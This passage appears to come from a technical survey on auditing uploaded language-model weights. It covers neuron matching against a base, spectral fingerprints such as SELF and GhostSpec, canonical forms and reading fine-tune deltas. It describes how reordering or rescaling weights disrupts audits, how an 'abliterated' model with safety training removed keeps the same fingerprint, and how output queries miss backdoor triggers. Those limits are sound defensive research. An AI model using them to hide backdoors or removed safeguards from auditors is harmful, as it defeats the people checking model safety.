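Some descendants have more or fewer layers than their base, or fewer neurons, so subtracting one file directly from the other isn't possible. The same matching methods can show which parts correspond.

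SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model built from the layers of Mistral-7B-v0.1. MDIR compared the value matrices of every pair of layers and found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's technical report states. Mistral has 32 layers, so 16 of them appear twice in SOLAR. Each copy has its own delta from the same base layer.

Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, or removing parts of it. Counting from 1, MDIR matched the smaller model's 16 layers to layers 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30, 31 and 32 of the larger one. Zhu and colleagues' robust test found 13 of these 16 matches and no conflicting ones. MDIR examines attention values and the robust test examines hidden neurons, so their agreement is good evidence that the matches are right.

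Pruning also removes neurons within a layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons per layer, compared with 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first layer, Zhu and colleagues matched the smaller model's neurons to neurons spread across the larger model's full range of positions, so keeping the first 8,192 rows of the base would give the wrong delta. An auditor has to select the matching neurons and stream coordinates from the base before subtracting. The resulting delta covers only the weights that survived pruning, and it includes the effects of any training Meta did afterward to repair the smaller model.

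Neither method identifies the direct parent. Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can't yet determine which of two related models is closer to a third, so a successful match doesn't show which model to subtract.

### Treating a non-identity match as a finding

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves neurons in place, so an auditor could match every upload to its stated base and report any permutation other than the identity. The auditor would then undo the reordering and examine the delta as usual. The report is useful even if the auditor recovers the original order perfectly, because it shows that something other than ordinary fine-tuning happened to the file.

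The rule must distinguish moved neurons from changed ones. A moved neuron has a cosine near 1 with a base neuron at another position and near 0 with the base neuron at its own position. A neuron that training changed heavily has a low cosine with every base neuron, and a near-duplicate has a high cosine with two. Only the first pattern is clear evidence of reordering. The rule should not require a minimum number of moved neurons, because swapping just two can add a false term with a norm as large as that of a light fine-tune's whole delta.

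A non-identity match can have several innocent causes:

- A compression tool may have rotated the weights before rounding them.
- The owner may have rewritten the model to prevent unauthorized merging, as in the defenses that Guo and colleagues tested.
- The rewrite may be a watermark that identifies the customer who received the copy.
- The file may come from a different software format. For example, converting Llama weights from Meta's format to Hugging Face's reorders the columns within query and key heads, because the two programs pair the columns differently for RoPE.
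- The stated base may be wrong, or the upload may be a pruned or deepened descendant.

The finding is therefore a reason to ask the uploader for an explanation, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. An identity match doesn't prove the upload is safe either, because a backdoored fine-tune can have every neuron in its original place. An uploader can also rescale neurons or change the value-output basis without moving any neuron. Comparing the lengths of matching rows would catch most large rescalings.

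An uploader with an innocent reason for reordering the weights can supply the permutation, and anyone can check it by undoing it and comparing the result with the base. Owners who use the reordering as a watermark or to prevent merging may refuse, because publishing the permutation would let others undo the reordering. But if the base is public, refusing gives little protection, since anyone can recover the permutation by matching the upload to the base.

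## Invariant features and canonical forms

Matching requires a base to match against, and it can fail when an uploader makes a general change to the value-output basis. An auditor can avoid matching by using invariant features, which are quantities that a given rewrite of the weights doesn't change. These features are good for identifying which family a model comes from. An auditor can also convert every file to a canonical form, as W2T does for LoRA adapters. Neither method is a good substitute for matching when the goal is to read a delta.

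### Why singular values survive reordering

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the columns of V. Reordering the rows of W with P and the columns with R gives

PWR = (PU) Σ (RᵀV)ᵀ

Reordering coordinates doesn't change lengths or angles, so PWR has the same singular values Σ as W. The argument also works for rotations. In the toy network, the singular values of the incoming weights are 1.384 and 0.845 for the base, and 1.399 and 0.888 for both versions of the fine-tune.

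A small update changes singular values only slightly. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses Weyl's inequality to show that no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the delta. In the toy network the changes are 0.014 and 0.044, and the limit is 0.051.

Rescaling individual neurons does change a matrix's singular values, and so does stretching an attention basis. Multiplying paired matrices together removes both problems. For a query-key change of basis S,

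(QS)(K(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QSS⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

For hidden neurons reordered by P and rescaled by D,

(W_down D⁻¹Pᵀ)(PD W_up) = W_down W_up

If the uploader also rotates the residual stream by U, a product M becomes UMUᵀ, which has the same singular values. Rescaled normalization gains would change those values, so an auditor should first multiply the gains into the matrices that follow.

### Fingerprints for tracing ancestry

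HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) was an early fingerprint of this kind. It has two scores. PCS is the cosine similarity between the two models' parameters, so it depends on the order of the parameters. ICS compares invariant terms computed from the weights and a set of chosen input tokens.

Sources disagree about ICS. *SELF* lists it as resistant to permutation, while *REEF* (2024) reports that it fell to nearly 0 when the weights were permuted. But *REEF* also reports that a comparison of the models' outputs fell to nearly 0. A function-preserving permutation can't change the outputs, so the one *REEF* tested probably didn't preserve the function. According to *SELF*, a dishonest accuser can also make unrelated models look similar under ICS by choosing the input tokens.

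*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares models by the largest singular values of the query-key and value-output products in each layer. It needs no input tokens. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first finds the best alignment between the layers. On 55 pairs of models it reached an F1 score of 0.987 (1 is perfect), although the cutoff was the one that worked best on those same pairs.

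GhostSpec's similarity score between Llama 2 7B and a rescaled or permuted copy was 0.976, which seems to be the highest value its formula can give. The PCS score fell to 0.597 for rescaling and 0.386 for permutation. However, the permutation result is weak evidence for GhostSpec because the test shuffled hidden neurons and GhostSpec uses only attention matrices.

SELF builds a model's fingerprint from only its queries and keys. It combines the top 256 singular values of QKᵀ with the top 256 eigenvalues of QᵀK from the first eight layers. A change of basis turns QᵀK into SᵀQᵀK(Sᵀ)⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. SELF treats two models as related if the distance between their fingerprints is below 24. The table shows some of its results.

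| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B and a copy with its residual stream reordered | 0.0049 |
| OPT-1.3B and a copy with new query-key bases in eight layers | 0.0259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and the closest of ten unrelated models | 44.93 |
| Llama 2 7B and the closest of ten unrelated models | 34.53 |

Rewriting therefore has almost no effect, and even continued pretraining on trillions of tokens keeps the model within the cutoff. Deliberate evasion also seems difficult. Zhang, Xu and Zheng fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to move its fingerprint away from the original, but the distance stayed below 17 even after the model's performance deteriorated badly.

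*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reduces each weight matrix to one number that describes how quickly the larger eigenvalues of WᵀW fall off. When the hidden neurons were shuffled, ordinary cosine similarity fell to 0.00, while the paper's similarity score stayed at 1.00. This is a more direct test than GhostSpec's because the signature includes the shuffled matrices. Matching each of 128 derived models, including fine-tunes, to the most similar of eight base models identified the correct base 98.4% of the time.

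Their results also show why a fixed similarity cutoff is risky. Four of six models unrelated to Llama 2 7B scored 0.80 to 0.94 with GhostSpec, while two real descendants scored 0.80 and 0.83. With their own method, the original LLaMA 7B, which they count as unrelated, scored 0.92, while three pairs of models related by merging scored only 0.80 to 0.87.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the gate matrices. This helps in SiLU layers, where an uploader can rescale the up matrix but not the gate matrix. The paper reports that similarity remains stable after instruction tuning, rounding, pruning and distillation.

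### What a fingerprint leaves out

A fingerprint that hardly changes during fine-tuning is good for tracing ancestry, but for the same reason it contains little information about what the fine-tuning did. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) scored pairs of models on how similarly the size of each kind of weight matrix varies from layer to layer. Every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.998 against both a version fine-tuned on a quarter of the Alpaca instruction dataset and a version fine-tuned on all of it.

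Their second measure compares the leading output directions, the columns of U. It did distinguish these fine-tunes, falling from 0.976 with 10% of the data to 0.889 with all of it. But shuffling a layer's neurons turns U into PU for the gate and up matrices, so this measure works only if the fine-tunes share a neuron order.

More worryingly, SELF gave the same distance from Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6330, for the instruct version and for an "abliterated" version, which somebody has edited to stop it from refusing requests. Such edits usually change the matrices that write to the residual stream, and SELF doesn't use those matrices. A fingerprint can therefore identify a model's base correctly but fail to detect the removal of its safety training.

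Using singular values from more matrices would help only a little. To first order, a delta Δ changes the singular value σᵢ by uᵢᵀΔvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. An up-projection matrix in Qwen2.5-7B has about 67.9 million entries but only 3,584 singular values. If the delta pointed in a random direction, the changes in those values would capture about 0.005% of its squared length.

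Products of weight matrices preserve much more information if the uploader didn't change the residual stream's coordinates. Subtracting the base's W_down W_up from the upload's gives a full matrix in those coordinates, whatever the order of the neurons. In the toy network, the product of the outgoing and incoming weights changes from (−0.360, −0.820) to (−0.333, −0.842) in both versions of the fine-tune. However, the product sums over all the neurons, so it can't show which neuron changed, and changes to different neurons can cancel. It also leaves out the activation function between the two matrices.

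### The spectrum of an unaligned delta

Spectral features of a delta can be used without alignment only if the base and the fine-tune are in the same order. Reordering both gives P(W + Δ) − PW = PΔ, which has the same singular values as Δ because reordering a matrix doesn't change its singular values. Reordering only the fine-tune gives P(W + Δ) − W, whose singular values generally differ from those of Δ.

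| Toy network's incoming weights | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune, original order | 1.399 and 0.888 |
| Fine-tune, neurons 1 and 2 swapped | 1.399 and 0.888 |
| Delta, original order | 0.051 and 0.020 |
| Delta, neurons 1 and 2 swapped | 2.126 and 0.030 |

The spectral detectors of poisoned LoRA adapters avoid this problem unless the uploader merges the adapter into the base and shuffles the result.

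An auditor can still get a lower bound on the size of the delta without alignment. The toy network's second singular value changed by 0.044, so by Weyl's inequality the delta's largest singular value is at least that large. Its true value is 0.051. In other cases the bound can be far too low, since a fine-tune that rotated W would leave every singular value unchanged.

### Normalizing and sorting neurons

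A canonical form keeps all the weights. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, describe one for a network with a single hidden ReLU layer:

1. For each neuron, let a be its incoming weights and bias, v its outgoing weight, and r the length of a.
2. Replace (a, v) with (a/r, rv), which leaves the neuron's contribution to the output unchanged. If r is zero, replace the neuron with zeros.
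3. Sort the neurons by their first number, using the second to break ties, and so on.

Equivalent weights give the same result, for the following reasons:

- Rescaling a neuron to (sa, v/s) multiplies r by s, so normalizing gives (sa/(sr), sr·v/s) = (a/r, rv), as before.
- Reordering changes only the order of the list, which sorting then fixes.

For a fixed number of inputs, the time needed to compute the canonical form of a layer with h neurons grows as h log h, much more slowly than the time needed for matching. The canonical form accounts for reordering and positive rescaling of neurons, but not for other rewrites.

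Sorting is discontinuous, so a small change in weights can produce a large difference between sorted lists. Suppose that two normalized neurons have incoming weights (0.600, 0.800) and (0.601, −0.799), and that fine-tuning moves the first to (0.602, 0.798). That neuron has moved by less than 0.003, but it now comes second. Subtracting the sorted lists makes both neurons appear to change by about 1.6.

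Such swaps would be common in a large layer. If the weights are roughly normally distributed and fine-tuning changes each neuron by a fraction ρ of its length, a typical neuron in a layer of h neurons moves past about hρ/√(2π) others in the sorted order. For a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, with h = 18,944 and ρ = 0.015, that is about 113 places. Almost no neuron would keep its position, and neighbors in the list would be unrelated apart from their first number. Sorting the base and the fine-tune separately would therefore damage the delta about as much as a random shuffle.

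Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous canonical form exists for reorderings of two or more points with two or more coordinates each, so a cleverer sorting rule can't be continuous either. Two points in a plane show why. If points A and B circle each other for half a turn, each ends where the other began. They never meet, so a continuous rule that lists A first at the start must list it first throughout. The rule therefore lists the same two locations in opposite orders at the start and end, but a canonical form must give the same list both times.

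Sorting single numbers is continuous because they can't trade places on a line without meeting, so a sorted list of singular values doesn't have the same problem. Dym and colleagues restore continuity for points by taking a suitably weighted average over several orderings. For n distinct points with d coordinates, their bound on the number of orderings is (n − 1)d, or about 68 million for the incoming weights of one up matrix in Qwen2.5-7B.

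Using the base's order avoids the problem for ordinary fine-tunes. Each uploaded neuron goes to the position of its match in the base, so the auditor never sorts the fine-tune by its own weights, and near-ties in a coordinate no longer matter. Two neurons can change places only if fine-tuning moves them far enough to break the half-distance condition. By the theorem, this rule must also be discontinuous, but its jumps are far from the base. Normalizing and sorting is still useful for checking whether two files are exact rewrites of each other.

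### Testing weight readers with equivalent weights

Cha and colleagues tested how much weight readers depend on these arbitrary choices. They used small networks that each encode one image by mapping a position in it to the brightness or color there. For the first test, they trained 480 networks with 32 hidden ReLU neurons, each from its own random weights, to draw one of six shapes. The readers' task was to identify the shape from the weights. They then reordered the neurons of 120 test networks, rescaled them by random powers of two from 1/16 to 16, or did both.

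| What the reader uses | Original | Reordered | Rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 96.7% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| The same, after normalizing | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Individual neurons, ignoring order | 96.7% | 96.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| The same, after normalizing | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Individual neurons, ignoring order, with rewritten copies in training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
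| All weights in file order | 32.5% | 38.3% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| All weights, normalized and sorted | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| The network's output at 81 points | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Random guessing would be 16.7% accurate. Rescaling caused the drops from 96.7% to 24.2% and 20.0%, since both readers already ignored neuron order, and normalizing was enough to fix them. Sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the reader that used all the weights in order, but its accuracy stayed well below that of the readers that ignored order.

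Accuracy can also understate the dependence. On networks encoding handwritten digits, the reader trained with rewritten copies lost 10.5 percentage points of accuracy after both rewrites, but it changed its answer for 38% of the digits. Some of the new answers corrected earlier mistakes. On 10,000 networks encoding photographs with sine activations, an equivalent shift of the biases lowered one published reader's accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6% but changed 7.3% of its answers.

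Another experiment on the digits shows that invariance doesn't make information easy to use. Cha and colleagues gave a reader the activity of every hidden neuron at 169 points, along with the outgoing weights and output bias, all in canonical form. It identified 38.7% of the digits correctly. They then used the same numbers to compute the network's output at each point, multiplying each neuron's activity by its outgoing weight and adding the results. A reader given these outputs identified 81.5% correctly. The first reader had everything needed for this calculation but didn't learn to do it from 600 training networks. It also had far more inputs and parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate one cause of the gap.

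Cha and colleagues also asked two language models, Astra and Sol, to name the shape from the weights written out as text. After both rewrites, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for Astra and from 86.7% to 79.4% for Sol. The models often gave different answers even when the input was unchanged. A test of whether rewriting had changed the distribution of their answers was inconclusive (p = 0.162).

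All these experiments used small image encoders with one or two hidden layers, and the readers took whole networks as input rather than deltas. The results therefore can't show how much accuracy a reader of language-model deltas would lose. The same kind of audit would be straightforward for those deltas. Someone could rewrite a set of fine-tunes without changing their behavior, subtract the original base, and count how many of the reader's answers change, with and without matching.

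### Choosing a defense

Querying outputs worked best for the image encoders because 81 points cover a simple picture well. No set of prompts covers a language model's possible inputs in the same way, so an auditor who relies on querying can miss a backdoor's trigger.

| Approach | Needs the base | Rewrites it handles | What a reader can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to the base | Yes | Reorderings exactly, rotations and rescaling approximately | Nearly everything in the delta | Large deltas and general changes of basis |
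| Invariant features | Only for comparison | Those the feature cancels | Ancestry and a lower bound on the change | Little information about what the fine-tuning did |
| Normalizing and sorting | No | Reordering and positive rescaling of ReLU neurons | The whole network's weights | Tiny updates reorder the neurons and ruin the delta |
| Querying outputs | No | All function-preserving rewrites | Behavior on the chosen inputs | Misses behavior on other inputs |

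An auditor who doesn't know an upload's base can combine these approaches. The signature of Zhang, Prasad and colleagues can narrow the search to a few candidate bases. The auditor can then match the upload's neurons to each candidate's, choose the base that leaves the smallest delta, and examine that delta. Computing the signature took 337 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and it only has to be done once per model.
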